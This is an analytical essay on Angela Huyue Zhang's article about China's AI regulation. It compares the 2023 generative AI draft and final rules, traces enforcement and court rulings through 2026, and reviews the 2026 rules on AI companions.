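# Angela Huyue Zhang's "The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence"

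## Background: the tech crackdown, China's first AI rules and Zhang's theory of law as a signal

*The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* is a law-review article by Angela Huyue Zhang, a former antitrust lawyer who taught at the University of Hong Kong and is now a professor of law at the University of Southern California. Zhang argues that China does not regulate AI strictly, except to control political content. Many observers concluded otherwise because China was among the first countries to write binding rules for algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots. In her account, these rules give the Chinese public little protection. They mainly signal to companies, officials and judges that the leadership wants AI to grow, and give all of them a common plan. She expects Chinese firms to gain a short-term advantage over European and American ones. She also expects what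 she calls regulatory lag, a delay between the appearance of a harm and an effective official response that is long enough for a problem to grow into an accident or a disaster.

Zhang (2023) published the core of her argument in a newspaper column in October 2023, and in November she gave a talk at Columbia Law School, *The Promise and Perils of Chinese AI Regulation* (2023). A draft of the article was circulating by 7 February 2024, when Backer (2024) recommended it to readers of a law blog in *Coordinating, Waiving Responsibility?*. The Columbia Journal of Transnational Law posted the final article, part of Volume 63, on 21 January 2025. The account below follows the spring 2024 draft, and the printed text may differ in places.

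### The rules, and how others read them

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet and data regulator, is behind most of China's AI rules. Its predecessor belonged to the Communist Party's propaganda department. The CAC's first binding rules on algorithms, issued with three other agencies on 31 December 2021, cover the recommendation systems that determine what people see in a news feed or an online shop. The rules give users the right to switch recommendations off and bar platforms from using algorithms for excessive price discrimination. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, traces them to a party backlash in 2017 against ByteDance, whose news apps let software set the agenda of public discussion.

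In November 2022, China issued rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for deepfakes and other synthetic media. Providers must label content that could mislead the public and register users under their real names. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the rules were issued. The CAC responded in April 2023 with strict draft rules on generative AI. In July, it and six other agencies issued a milder final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which have been in force since 15 August 2023. They apply only to generative AI services offered to the public in China.

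All three sets of rules require a provider whose service could sway public opinion to complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the CAC, including details of how it trained the system. Generative AI providers must do this before launch, so Zhang calls it a licence, the first that any country had required for such services.

Some readers of these rules saw China as the world's leader in AI regulation. Zhang cites Sheehan, who thinks the United States could learn from the Chinese approach. He mainly argues that officials gain experience by writing narrow rules one after another, and that tools such as the algorithm registry make later regulations easier to build. Industry observers instead warned that so many duties on content, data, intellectual property and ethics would hold Chinese firms back. Zhang grants that this worry had some basis, given what Beijing had done to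 its internet companies since 2020.

Zhang objects that both camps take the strictness of the written rules at face value. This objection applies to less of Sheehan's argument than it seems to, because a registry can be a sound regulatory tool even if the officials who run it are lenient with firms, and another country could copy the registry without the leniency.

### Why Beijing would go easy on AI

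Zhang writes that technology both threatens and helps an authoritarian government. It lets citizens organise, which the Chinese Communist Party fears, but it also helps the state watch them and brings the growth and national prestige on which the party's legitimacy partly rests. Beijing therefore keeps tight control of information and treats the industry gently in most other respects.

Zhang gives several reasons for this gentle approach. One is that the state is not only the AI industry's regulator but also, as she writes in a short version of the paper, a policymaker, investor, supplier and customer. The central government launched at least ten AI initiatives between 2015 and 2018, and state "guidance funds" invest directly in AI companies. In facial recognition, the state has been both supplier and customer. Zhang told Hendrix (2024), in *How China Regulates Tech*, that the government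 gave firms large amounts of facial data for training and was then their biggest client. She argues that a government this involved in the industry has no strong commitment to regulate it strictly.

This reason is not enough to support her argument on its own. Zhang told The Wire China that consumer internet companies also had state-owned funds among their investors. She describes those investors as a protective shield, but they did not protect the companies from the crackdown in 2020.

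The economic slump fits the timing better. Zhang dates it to early 2023, after pandemic controls, the campaign against internet companies and intervention in the property market had damaged confidence. Youth unemployment passed 20 percent that June. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, put overall growth at 3.1 percent in 2022 and 5.4 percent in 2023, so the slump she describes appears more in jobs and investment than in the growth figures. But they agree with her that economic trouble softened the generative AI rules.

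In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of the advanced processors that developers need to train large models. The early effect was modest, because Chinese firms had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the restrictions, but Chinese officials could not have known that at the time. In Zhang's view, the controls raised the stakes of the rivalry and gave the Chinese government even less reason to burden its own firms.

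Her last reason is now the most dated. AI could cause job losses, discrimination, misinformation and breaches of privacy, but Zhang wrote in early 2024 that none of these had become an immediate or significant threat to stability. Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* describes a steep rise over two years in fear of AI unemployment among ordinary people, policy specialists and, as far as outsiders can tell, senior party officials. By Zhang's own logic, that fear should weaken the case for leniency, at least on jobs.

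### Law as a signal

To explain why Beijing would write rules for an industry it wants to grow, as well as subsidise it, Zhang turns to theories of why people obey the law. Under the deterrence account, which she associates with the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, people obey because they fear sanctions. Under the legitimacy account, they obey from a sense of duty, and the psychologist Tom Tyler found evidence that this duty depends on whether they trust the authorities' procedures. In *The Expressive Powers of Law* (2015), the law professor Richard McAdams added that law also has expressive power, the ability to change behaviour by what it communicates, apart from any sanction or felt duty.

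McAdams divides this power into two functions. The coordination function comes from Thomas Schelling's work in game theory. When two drivers approach each other on a road that has no rule, they are equally safe if both keep left or both keep right, so each cares only about matching the other. Once a law names the right-hand side, keeping right stands out as the solution, which Schelling called a focal point. The drivers will then keep right even without police, because each expects the other to.

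The information function works by changing what people believe. In McAdams's version, the passage of a law is mainly evidence of what others in society approve of, and people adjust their conduct accordingly. Zhang adapts this idea to China, where she argues that a law lets firms, officials and courts infer what the leadership wants.

Curtis Milhaupt and Katharina Pistor had already applied similar ideas to business law. According to Zhang, they argued in *Law & Capitalism* (2008) that law also coordinates market participants and signals where policy is going, and that protecting property is not the main way it helps an economy. They expected coordination to dominate in centralised systems and protection in decentralised ones. They thought Chinese corporate law since the early 1980s had often mattered more as a signal than as protection. Zhang says the same of the AI rules, and gives three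 reasons why expressive power should matter so much in China.

Most basically, policy outranks law in China. Officials owe their careers to superiors, and courts lack independence, so both watch for changes in what top leaders want and use their discretion accordingly. Where the law is vague, people also read its silence as a signal. Zhang's example is the "variable interest entity", a structure that almost all Chinese internet companies used to raise money abroad although China restricts foreign investment in the sector. Foreign investors buy shares in an offshore holding company, often in the Cayman Islands. The holding company sets up a Chinese subsidiary, which signs contracts with the separate Chinese company that runs the business. In those contracts, the Chinese company promises to pass on its profits. No law expressly allowed or forbade this structure. In 2015 the Ministry of Commerce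 proposed stricter controls in a draft Foreign Investment Law. The final law of 2019 did not mention the structure, and investors took the omission as a sign that Beijing would continue to tolerate it.

Legislation is also a more credible signal than a policy statement because it takes more effort to produce. Chinese ministries pursue separate missions and often contradict one another in public. They have to settle their differences to pass a law, so the final text shows which side won. Zhang's example is the E-Commerce Law, whose first draft had eight detailed provisions on data protection. Most of them disappeared after technology firms lobbied heavily, and she reads the lenient result as a strong pro-growth signal that helped the market expand. The law is more convincing as a signal than as a cause of growth. By her own account, China's e-commerce market had been the world's largest since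 2013, and the first draft dates from 2017, so the law may have reassured the industry but cannot explain how it became so large.

Finally, Beijing uses law to mobilise its officials. Chinese governments have long used campaigns to break through bureaucratic routine, and these usually open with new rules. On 2 November 2020 four financial regulators published draft rules on small online loans, which would have required a lender to put up at least 30 percent of any loan it funded jointly with a bank. The next day the authorities halted the share sale of Ant Group, the world's largest financial technology company. About a week later the antitrust authority published draft guidelines for online platforms. In Zhang's account the two drafts gave the whole bureaucracy a focal point, and regulators of banking, competition, data security and education all moved against large internet firms.

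Neither text was yet in force, so fear of a penalty under them cannot explain the rush. But the state halted Ant's share sale between the two drafts, an act of raw power that no official could miss. The episode does not show how much of the mobilising was due to the drafts and how much to Ant's fall.

### The crackdown and the High Wire cycle

The tech crackdown followed, a 2020–2022 campaign of antitrust, financial and data enforcement against China's large internet companies. Zhang sees it as more than an attack on private business. Ant presented itself as a technology company, which greatly raised its valuation and let it avoid the licences and capital rules that apply to financial firms. Just before the share sale, investors valued it at about $320 billion, more than JPMorgan. The central bank had watched two private financial groups collapse and feared it would have to rescue a third.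 Then Jack Ma, who controlled Ant, attacked the regulators in a speech in October 2020, and they took the matter to the top leadership.

Alibaba, Ma's e-commerce company, is the best evidence that a signal can hurt a company more than a sanction. On Christmas Eve 2020, the antitrust authority announced in a single sentence that it was investigating the firm. The share price fell by more than 13 percent the next trading day, wiping out over $100 billion in market value. Four months later, the authority fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, a record for Chinese antitrust enforcement, and the shares rose on the news. This supports Zhang's view of how closely people in China read official intentions, but the signal here was an enforcement notice, and her theory depends on people reading legislation the same way.

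In *High Wire* (2024), her book on the crackdown, Zhang fits these events into a cycle. While the leadership favours a sector, agencies do too little because none wants to obstruct a priority set from above. Problems build up, and the leaders learn of them late because bad news gets lost or distorted on its way up. Once the leaders signal a change, the agencies do too much. Each wants to prove its loyalty and expand its authority, and few courts or firms resist. News of the damage to the market also reaches the leaders late, and policy then loosens again. The strict phase lasted about 18 months, until clear signs of easing in early 2022. Afterwards regulators were nervous about even routine steps. When the gaming regulator published draft rules in December 2023, the market reacted so badly that, in Zhang's view, any agency would have to be extremely cautious.

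Zhang places AI at the very beginning of such a cycle. In June 2024, she told Hendrix that regulation would stay lax until "something really bad" happened.

Singer and Sheehan also describe a cycle, but they give it a different cause. In their account, China's leaders loosen control when they feel technologically behind and the economy is weak, and tighten it when they feel strong. The 2023 rules fit both accounts. Zhang expects leniency to end after a visible harm, whereas Singer and Sheehan expect it to end when leaders regain confidence. The success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek in early 2025 restored that confidence, and Singer and Sheehan soon saw early signs of tightening, though no disaster had occurred. These included new rules for labelling AI-generated content and reports that some DeepSeek staff had given up their passports. The labelling rules are only weak evidence against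 Zhang, however, because they concern control of information, where she never expected leniency.

If policy swings like this, a lenient rule reassures investors only to the extent that they believe it will last. Zhang concedes that many of the AI rules are interim and so commit the government only weakly, which makes them less useful as signals and focal points, especially in the long run. She also argues that a higher-ranking law sends a stronger signal, because more powerful people had to agree to it. By that reasoning, the Interim Measures, which seven agencies issued and which rank below a national law, send a weaker signal than a national law would.

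Later lawmaking has done little to strengthen the commitment. China still has no single AI statute, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, although a 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added an article on AI. In April 2026, the CAC and four other agencies issued rules on AI companions, which a blog at the University of Cologne describes as the first national rules of their kind anywhere. The agencies again labelled the measures provisional.

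## The 2023 generative AI rules: what changed between the draft and the final text

Zhang's main evidence that Beijing regulates AI leniently is the difference between the draft rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China released in April 2023 and the Interim Measures that seven agencies issued in July. Zhang argues that the final text is much weaker, and that investors, officials and judges could infer from the change that supporters of AI development within the government had prevailed over those who wanted strict control.

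Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated the draft in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Their translation and the final text, the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), support most of Zhang's comparison. But some changes added to providers' duties, and the change she considers most important may be smaller than it looks.

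| Subject | April 2023 draft | July 2023 Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing and using generative AI products, and providing services to the public (art. 2) | Services to the public only, with an explicit exemption for companies, universities and others that do not serve the public (art. 2) |
| Security assessment and algorithm filing | All public services, before launch (art. 6) | Only services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people (art. 17) |
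| Accuracy of output | Output must be true and accurate (art. 4(4)) | "Effective measures" to increase accuracy and reliability (art. 4(5)) |
| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity (art. 7(4)) | "Effective measures" to increase the same qualities (art. 7(4)) |
| Forbidden output | Filtering, plus retraining or similar steps within three months (art. 15) | Prompt removal, correction and a report to regulators, with no fixed deadline (art. 14) |
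| User data | No profiling of users and no sharing of their inputs, unless other laws allow it (art. 11) | No unnecessary collection and no illegal retention or sharing; no ban on profiling (art. 11) |
| Misuse by users | Suspension or termination for illegal or unethical conduct (art. 19) | Anything from a warning to termination, for illegal conduct only, plus a report to regulators (art. 14) |
| Overreliance and addiction | Safeguards for all users (art. 10) | Safeguards for minors (art. 10) |
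| Fines where other laws set no penalty | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (art. 20) | None (art. 21) |
| Political content | Must reflect "core socialist values" (art. 4(1)) | Must uphold "core socialist values" (art. 4(1)) |

Under the draft, a provider would have broken the rules whenever its chatbot stated something false, however careful the provider had been. Under the final text, it breaks them only if it fails to take effective measures. Zhang compares this to a move from strict liability, where fault is irrelevant, towards negligence, where the provider's care matters. However, Article 4(1) still forbids false and harmful information that other laws prohibit, and Article 9 still makes the provider responsible as the producer of the content.

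The three-month deadline worried developers because retraining a large model is very expensive. The agencies removed the deadline but kept the duty to correct the model, and they added a duty to report illegal content to regulators. Similarly, when users misuse a service, the provider can now start with a warning and no longer has to punish breaches of "business ethics", but it must keep records of illegal use and report it. These changes make compliance easier for providers without making the rules more lenient for users whom the state wants to find.

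The privacy changes more clearly favour companies. The draft would have banned providers from profiling users based on what they typed, but the final text dropped this ban. A new rule against collecting unnecessary personal information only partly makes up for its removal.

Zhang gives the most weight to Article 2, which exempts research and business software from the Interim Measures. It is unclear how much of this the draft would have covered. The draft's English translation lists research, development and use separately from services to the public, but the Chinese sentence can also be read as covering only those who develop or use AI products to serve the public. Lawyers at the firm Covington seem to have read it the second way, describing the draft in Inside Privacy's *China Proposes Draft Measures to Regulate Generative AI* (2023) as covering services "provided to the public in mainland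 China". On that reading, the agencies mostly removed a doubt about the rules' scope, which still helps a company deciding whether to invest.

The narrower security assessment is a clearer concession, and it helps small firms most. As Zhang (2023) noted in *Chinese Regulators Give AI Firms a Helping Hand*, large technology companies have the money and staff to get through an approval process anyway.

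The agencies conceded very little on political content. They dropped a vague ban on anything that might upset the economic or social order, but added one on harming the nation's image. Zhang repeats a joke from China's technology industry that engineers now had to teach machines how not to speak.

### Two firms under the final rules

A firm that sells a contract-review model to other companies' legal departments, and offers nothing to the public, would be exempt under Article 2 of the Interim Measures. The Measures would not require it to undergo a security assessment, file its algorithm, uphold core socialist values, or correct the model when it makes a mistake.

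The firm must still follow general laws. Contracts contain names, salaries and trade secrets, so the firm needs consent or another legal basis under the Personal Information Protection Law to train on the personal details. The Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the ordinary rules on copyright and trade secrets also apply. If the model misses a dangerous clause, the customer would normally have to rely on its agreement with the firm.

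If the firm then puts a free version on a public website, it becomes a provider and takes on the general duties about training data, privacy and complaints. It would probably still avoid the security assessment, since a tool that flags risky clauses has little influence on public opinion. The rules are harder to apply if the firm sells access through a programming interface, which lets customers build the model into their own software. This is a generative AI service under Article 22, but no article defines "the public", so whether the rules cover it may depend on who can sign up.

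A firm launching a consumer chatbot must do far more. It must use lawfully obtained training data, write clear rules for the workers who label the data, and check samples of their work. A general chatbot can influence public opinion, so the firm must also carry out the security assessment and file its algorithm. Once the service is running, it must sign agreements with registered users, state who the chatbot is for, and take steps to prevent minors from becoming addicted.

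If a user then gets the chatbot to write a call for separatism, the firm has to stop the output, remove it, correct the model and tell the regulators. If the user broke the law, the firm must also act against the user, keep the records and report the case. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from and how the algorithm works. Under the April draft, the same firm would also have been responsible for every false statement and faced the three-month deadline. The contract-review firm could not have been sure it was exempt.

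### Five targets for coordination

The Interim Measures also contain articles that support AI development without restricting anyone. Article 5 supports cooperation between companies, universities and other bodies, and Article 6 encourages work on chips, shared computing power and public training data. Zhang sees these articles as serving the coordination function, because they give many separate actors a common plan. She connects them to *juguo*, a "whole of society" method of mobilisation that dates from the planned economy and has been revived by Beijing since 2019. Article 3 of the draft had already promised state support for home-grown AI technology, but the final version, issued in July, is much more detailed.

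Zhang starts with the central ministries. The CAC wrote the draft alone, and seven agencies signed the final text, which requires each of them to supervise generative AI in its own field. Zhang sees three of the new signatories as a counterweight to the CAC: the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planner, and the science and industry ministries.

The number of signatures is weak evidence for this. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, records that the CAC also issued the drafts on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis alone, and that four agencies signed the final rules on recommendation algorithms and three signed those on deep synthesis. The CAC normally adds partners at the end, which Sheehan explains wins the other ministries' support and helps with enforcement.

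Which agencies signed the final text is more informative than how many did. The NDRC and the science ministry had signed neither of the two earlier sets of rules, though the industry ministry had signed both. Singer and Sheehan (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) point out that the NDRC signed second, after the CAC, and that the order of signatures in China partly reflects influence. Unlike the draft, the final text also cites the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress, which the science ministry oversees.

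Zhang's other targets are mostly outside the central government. On industry and universities, she cites a study by Jeffrey Ding and Jenny Xiao of 26 large Chinese models released between 2020 and 2022. More than half of them benefited from partnerships with leading universities or research institutes.

Data and computing power need coordination because good Chinese text is scarce. Only about 1.5 percent of websites are in Chinese, compared with 56 percent in English, and companies such as Tencent keep their platforms' content closed to outsiders. By late August 2023, the city of Beijing had released 59 training datasets from 26 organisations.

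Article 6 also encourages China to help write international rules. In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls for developing countries to have a larger voice. He did so a day after the United States tightened its chip restrictions, and Zhang suspects that he wanted to rally support against them.

Shenzhen passed China's first local law to promote AI in August 2022, and Shanghai followed the same year. Both laws sort AI applications by risk. High-risk applications need an assessment in advance, while medium-risk and low-risk ones need only disclosure beforehand and monitoring afterwards. Neither law explains how to tell which tier an application belongs to. Zhang thinks the cities left this gap on purpose, to avoid holding back the industry or contradicting a future national law, and that such risk provisions are often little more than formalities.

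The dates conflict with the claim that the Interim Measures coordinated all this. The university partnerships and both city laws came first, and the city of Beijing announced its plan for training data in May 2023, two months before the final text. The Interim Measures may have confirmed a direction these actors had already taken, but they cannot have caused it. Zhang's claim that the central government's signal would discourage local governments from adding their own restrictions is more defensible, because it concerns what came next.

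Cities can also influence the central government. Ma (2024), in *Regulation in pursuit of artificial intelligence (AI) sovereignty*, argues that local officials compete to attract AI firms because their promotion depends on economic results, and that Beijing then turns the policies that work into national ones. Wuhan, for example, offers selected research teams 5 million yuan (about $700,000). Zhang acknowledges research that credits much of China's progress to this sort of competition, but argues that it is often excessive and badly coordinated, so the central government needs law to get people to work together.

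A shared focal point can make that problem worse. Unlike drivers choosing a side of the road, thirty provinces do not all gain by making the same choice. Ma gives the example of Henan, an agricultural province without a leading technology company, which announced in October 2024 that it would build the capacity to train large language models. She expects the costs to cancel out any gains.

### Why the agencies softened the draft

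People who have compared the two texts agree that the final one is easier on industry. They disagree about why it changed and whether the change reveals anything about what China's leaders wanted.

Lobbying is one possible reason for the changes. According to Singer and Sheehan, the draft met "unprecedented pushback" from China's AI policy community. Scholars held roundtables and published proposed amendments. Baidu, which had released an invitation-only version of its Ernie Bot a month before the draft, quietly lobbied for similar changes. The final text adopted many of the scholars' suggestions.

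The CAC may also have expected to change the text. Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* calls the draft a "makeshift effort" to assert control over chatbots and show companies how existing laws applied to them. If the CAC wrote the draft in a hurry and then asked for comments, ordinary consultation would produce a milder final version.

Providers also could not have complied with some of the draft's requirements. Language models produce false statements, and nobody knew how to prevent this completely. Developers train them on text from millions of websites, so no provider could guarantee that all of it was true and objective. The regulator would therefore have had reason to rewrite those duties even if it had not cared about growth.

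The changes show a preference for growth only if a stricter regulator would have revised the same draft differently. Such a regulator might well have softened the accuracy requirement too, so that change is weak evidence of the preference. Still, the impossibility of meeting the requirement does not fully explain the change, because the CAC has kept unworkable provisions before. Its rules on recommendation algorithms still require platforms to "actively transmit positive energy", which Singer and Sheehan consider too vague to enforce. An agency can find such a rule useful if it wants a reason to punish a firm later.

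The deletion of the ban on profiling is better evidence for Zhang. Companies could have obeyed the ban, and they could have paid the fines, which were at most about $15,000, so technical difficulty doesn't explain why either was deleted. Consultation doesn't explain the deletions very well either, because in China it can also make rules stricter. In 2020 a magazine article about the dangers that delivery apps created for their riders caused a public outcry, and within a year the rules on recommendation algorithms included protections for workers. Most of the important changes in 2023 made the rules looser.

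Zhang also addresses the remaining explanations for the changes, lobbying and bargaining between agencies. She accepts that the final text looks like a compromise after hard negotiation, but argues that this makes it credible because the CAC visibly had to give ground. In her account, successful lobbying also shows investors that the government will listen to industry.

The answer explains what outsiders could learn from the text, but it does not show that anyone softened the rules to send a message. Zhang needs some intent of that kind to describe China's leniency as strategic. A compromise among seven agencies could have reassured investors without anyone in Beijing planning it. Zhang also gives no data on how investors reacted to the Interim Measures, nothing like the fall in Alibaba's share price in 2020.

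Sheehan's account of Chinese rule-making suggests less planning from the top. He finds that mid-level officials, academics, journalists and company researchers did most of the work on the AI rules, and he sees no sign that Xi managed the details. Xi sets the general direction, and officials will not contradict his stated wishes. If that is right, the Interim Measures show what the leadership was willing to accept, not necessarily what it wanted. Sheehan also finds that the CAC issues a new rule when the last one proves inadequate, so a lenient clause may not last.

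Ma attributes more strategy to the leadership than Sheehan does, but a different strategy from the one Zhang describes. In Ma's "dual-track" reading, central regulators combine restrictive and helpful rules, while local governments mostly help. She attributes the restrictions to pressure from Europe, the leader in regulation, and the help to competition with the United States, the leader in technology. Article 3 of the Interim Measures, which calls for "tolerant and prudent" regulation in her translation, is one of the helpful rules. She thinks Beijing chose a lighter approach than the European Union because the large AI companies in China are Chinese, whereas those in Europe are mostly American.

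Ma also sees the restrictions as signals, meant to show other countries that China is a responsible AI power. Zhang focuses on investors and officials at home and mostly leaves this purpose out. However, Sheehan's research counts against the European part of the explanation. He reports that Chinese policy analysts had hoped to learn from the EU's AI Act but had to go ahead without it because the Europeans were too slow, and that Chinese officials regard global leadership in AI governance as a small bonus. Control of information at home is a simpler explanation for the restrictions, and Sheehan and Zhang agree on that point.

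## How the rules were enforced, from August 2023 to late 2026

When Zhang wrote in early 2024, she had about six months of enforcement to judge by, and she thought it confirmed her view that the Interim Measures were lenient. On 31 August 2023, two weeks after the measures took effect, the CAC approved services from 11 firms, including Baidu, SenseTime and Baichuan. By January 2024, Zhang reports, more than 40 models and applications had approval. Lawyers and legal scholars she interviewed in Hong Kong in December 2023 told her that many firms now only had to register their security assessment with a local CAC office, where they had previously needed a licence before launch. She added that nobody had yet used China's AI laws to hold a Chinese AI firm accountable for AI-related infringement.

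### What the approval figures show

The CAC was approving services faster than Zhang thought. Its own count had already reached 64 by December 2023, according to *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025). Later totals come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and the CAC's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services* (2026), which covers the period up to 31 October 2026.

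| Date | Services filed with the CAC | Applications registered locally | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | not given | Cui |
| August 2024 | 188 | not given | Cui |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 | Digital Policy Alert |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 | MLex |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | CAC |

A start-up that builds an application on another company's filed model registers it locally and never needs national approval, so the lawyers were right about a large part of the market. A firm that offers its own model to the public still has to file with the CAC in Beijing, although it applies through the local office.

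These numbers support Zhang's claim that the approval process has not held the industry back. They tell us less about how strict the process is, because the CAC publishes completed filings but not the ones it refuses or delays. Zhang also points out that the draft technical standard for the assessment, from the national cybersecurity standards committee, concentrates on content, although it has detailed criteria for training data and model safety. A firm can pass by training its chatbot thoroughly to avoid forbidden subjects, so a high number of approvals is compatible with tight political control.

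Officials were much stricter with chatbots that had not gone through this process. By February 2023 they had told Tencent and Ant not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms, and shortly before the Interim Measures took effect, Apple had to remove more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store. This fits Zhang's split between strict control of information and light regulation of everything else. But these actions don't amount to a ban on foreign companies. The business news outlet Yicai (2026) reported in November that Apple had extended its Chinese filing for Apple Intelligence to tablets and laptops.

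Zhang also cites Robin Li, the founder of Baidu, who said in January 2024 that Chinese developers had introduced 238 large language models, of which only about 40 had approval. She interprets the difference as a gap in oversight, because the exemption for business software and research leaves much AI activity largely unregulated.

The same figure could also fit a restrictive regulator. If most of the other 198 developers wanted to serve the public and were still waiting for permission, the CAC was holding back five models for every one it let through. Li's numbers are not enough to tell whether this was so, because they don't separate models that needed no approval from those that were waiting, rejected or abandoned. The 40 approvals also included applications as well as models, so the two counts aren't directly comparable. The CAC's count almost tripled in the eight months after December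 2023, which could mean that a queue was clearing or that developers were releasing more products. The figure is poor evidence for either reading of the regulator, and Zhang's point about the exemption is stronger without it, because the point follows directly from Article 2.

### A copyright for an AI-generated picture

Zhang's evidence from the courts is a ruling by the Beijing Internet Court on 27 November 2023. A man named Li had used Stable Diffusion, an AI image generator, to make a picture of a young woman and had posted it online. A blogger named Liu used the picture, without Li's watermark, to illustrate a poem. Li sued, claiming that Liu had infringed his rights to be named as the author and to distribute the work online. He won an apology and 500 yuan (about $70).

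Chinese copyright law protects only works that reflect a person's original intellectual effort, so Liu could have infringed Li's copyright only if the picture met that test. The court found this effort in how Li chose and arranged his prompts and adjusted the generator's settings. It treated Stable Diffusion as a tool, comparable to a camera, and Li as the author. The US Copyright Office had generally refused to register such images, even when people had put considerable work into them.

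The presiding judge, Zhu Ge, later said in an interview that recognising copyright would encourage people to use AI for creative work and so help China's AI industry develop. This explanation is unusually direct support for Zhang's claim that Chinese judges follow Beijing's industrial goals. The case is weaker support for her claim of leniency, because the defendant was a blogger and the court did not excuse any AI company from anything. The court also did not decide whether developers may train their models on other people's copyrighted work, which affects their costs far more.

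Zhang thinks the ruling could backfire. Many people who make similar pictures with similar prompts may sue each other, which would force courts and legislators to revise copyright doctrine. She also expects protected AI content to flood the market and discourage human artists and writers. Developers need high-quality human work as training data, which is already scarce in Chinese, so a ruling meant to help the industry could slow it down. That conclusion is speculative. Cheap AI images compete with human artists whether or not anyone owns them, and if nobody owned them, customers could copy them for free, which might hurt artists more.

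### Court cases and penalties since 2024

Zhang's statement that no AI law had been used against a Chinese AI firm was soon out of date. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled against the operator of a website that let users generate pictures with another company's model. When users asked for Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, the website produced close copies, and the company that held the Chinese rights to the character sued. The court found that the operator had infringed the rights to reproduce and adapt the work. It also relied on the Interim Measures to decide how much care the operator should have taken. The operator had no channel for complaints, did not warn users about infringement and did not label its pictures as AI-generated.

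This ruling contradicts the claim that the rules offer the public little protection, at least for copyright owners who can afford to sue. But the remedy was mild. The website had to prevent further copies and pay 10,000 yuan (about $1,400), while the rights holder had asked for 300,000. The court also refused to order Ultraman pictures removed from the training data, because the operator had not trained the model.

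In a 2026 opinion, the Supreme People's Court based liability for generative AI software on fault. A person who suffers harm must therefore show that the provider was careless, which China's product liability rules would not require. The Hangzhou Internet Court applied the fault standard in dismissing a claim from a man to whom a chatbot had given false information about a university and promised 100,000 yuan if the answer was wrong.

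The opinion supports Zhang, who had described the same move from strict liability towards negligence in the Interim Measures. But fault is the ordinary basis of liability in Chinese tort law, as in many other countries, so the Supreme People's Court's decision not to be especially strict with AI developers doesn't quite amount to favouring them.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance in China*, reach a conclusion close to Zhang's on official penalties. They compare algorithm filing, labelling, security assessment and enforcement in China, the European Union and the United States, and find that China "rarely punishes digital platforms". They also find that Chinese enforcement concentrates on regulating companies, not on protecting users, and that the filing system focuses on influence over public opinion. These findings fit Zhang's split. However, theirs is a legal comparison,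 and punishment may be rare because companies are obeying or because officials are getting what they want without formal penalties.

There is good evidence that officials often do the latter. In April 2025 the CAC began a national campaign against the misuse of AI, and by June it reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products and removing about 960,000 pieces of content. The targets included services that had skipped the filing process and apps that made fake nude pictures of real people. A study that counted only fines would miss almost all of this. The enforcement of filing fits the split, but the action against fake nudes, which mainly harm the people in them, shows that the CAC does not act only against political content.

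The harshest known punishment was for pornography. In September 2025, a Shanghai court sentenced two developers of Alien Chat, an AI companion app, to prison over users' sexual conversations with its characters. The developers appealed. Compared with the dismissed claim over the university, the case suggests that Chinese developers risk far more from forbidden content than from false information.

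### The 2026 rules on AI companions

The hardest test of Zhang's theory comes from the rules on AI services that imitate a human personality and maintain an emotional relationship with the user. The rules cover addiction, manipulation, suicide and child safety, where she would expect Beijing to be lenient. The CAC published a draft, *Interim Measures for the Management of Human-like AI Interaction Services* (2025), on 27 December 2025. It issued the final version with four other agencies on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July.

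Companies seemed likely to resist the draft's clause on training data. An existing technical standard lets chatbot providers train their models on users' conversations by default, as long as users can reach the opt-out setting within four clicks. The draft would have required providers to get separate consent first. *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*, from political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI, presents a critique by Chen He, a data compliance manager at a Chinese securities firm. Chen asked readers whether they would agree if ByteDance's chatbot Doubao requested their data as soon as they opened it. He expected AI companies to protest together, because good training data is scarce and conversations help developers improve their models.

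The final rules are less strict. Article 16 requires separate consent only for conversations that contain sensitive personal information, according to the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation (2026). Many conversations still require that consent, because Chinese law counts health information as sensitive and people often tell AI companions about their health.

The agencies also narrowed the scope. The draft covered any service that interacted emotionally with people, but the final rules require the interaction to be "sustained", and they exempt customer service, work assistants, education and research. The regulator's final rules in 2023 were also narrower than its draft.

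Political content was again the exception. Ding had predicted that the agencies would weaken a requirement for training data to reflect "core socialist values", because it would be very hard to enforce. Article 11 of the final rules still requires training data to conform to those values. The agencies kept this requirement even though they gave way on privacy, which is what Zhang's split implies.

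The rest of the final text fits her theory much less well. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) sets out a long list of duties:

- Providers may not offer virtual partners or virtual relatives to anyone under 18, and need a parent's consent to offer other companion services to children under 14.
- They must identify minors and switch them to a restricted mode, in which parents can block characters, limit spending and receive safety alerts.
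- If a user appears to be at risk of suicide or self-harm, or faces a major financial loss, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.
- Providers must tell users that they are talking to AI, remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and let them leave without trying to keep them talking.
- They may not make it their aim to replace users' social lives, control their psychology or make them dependent.

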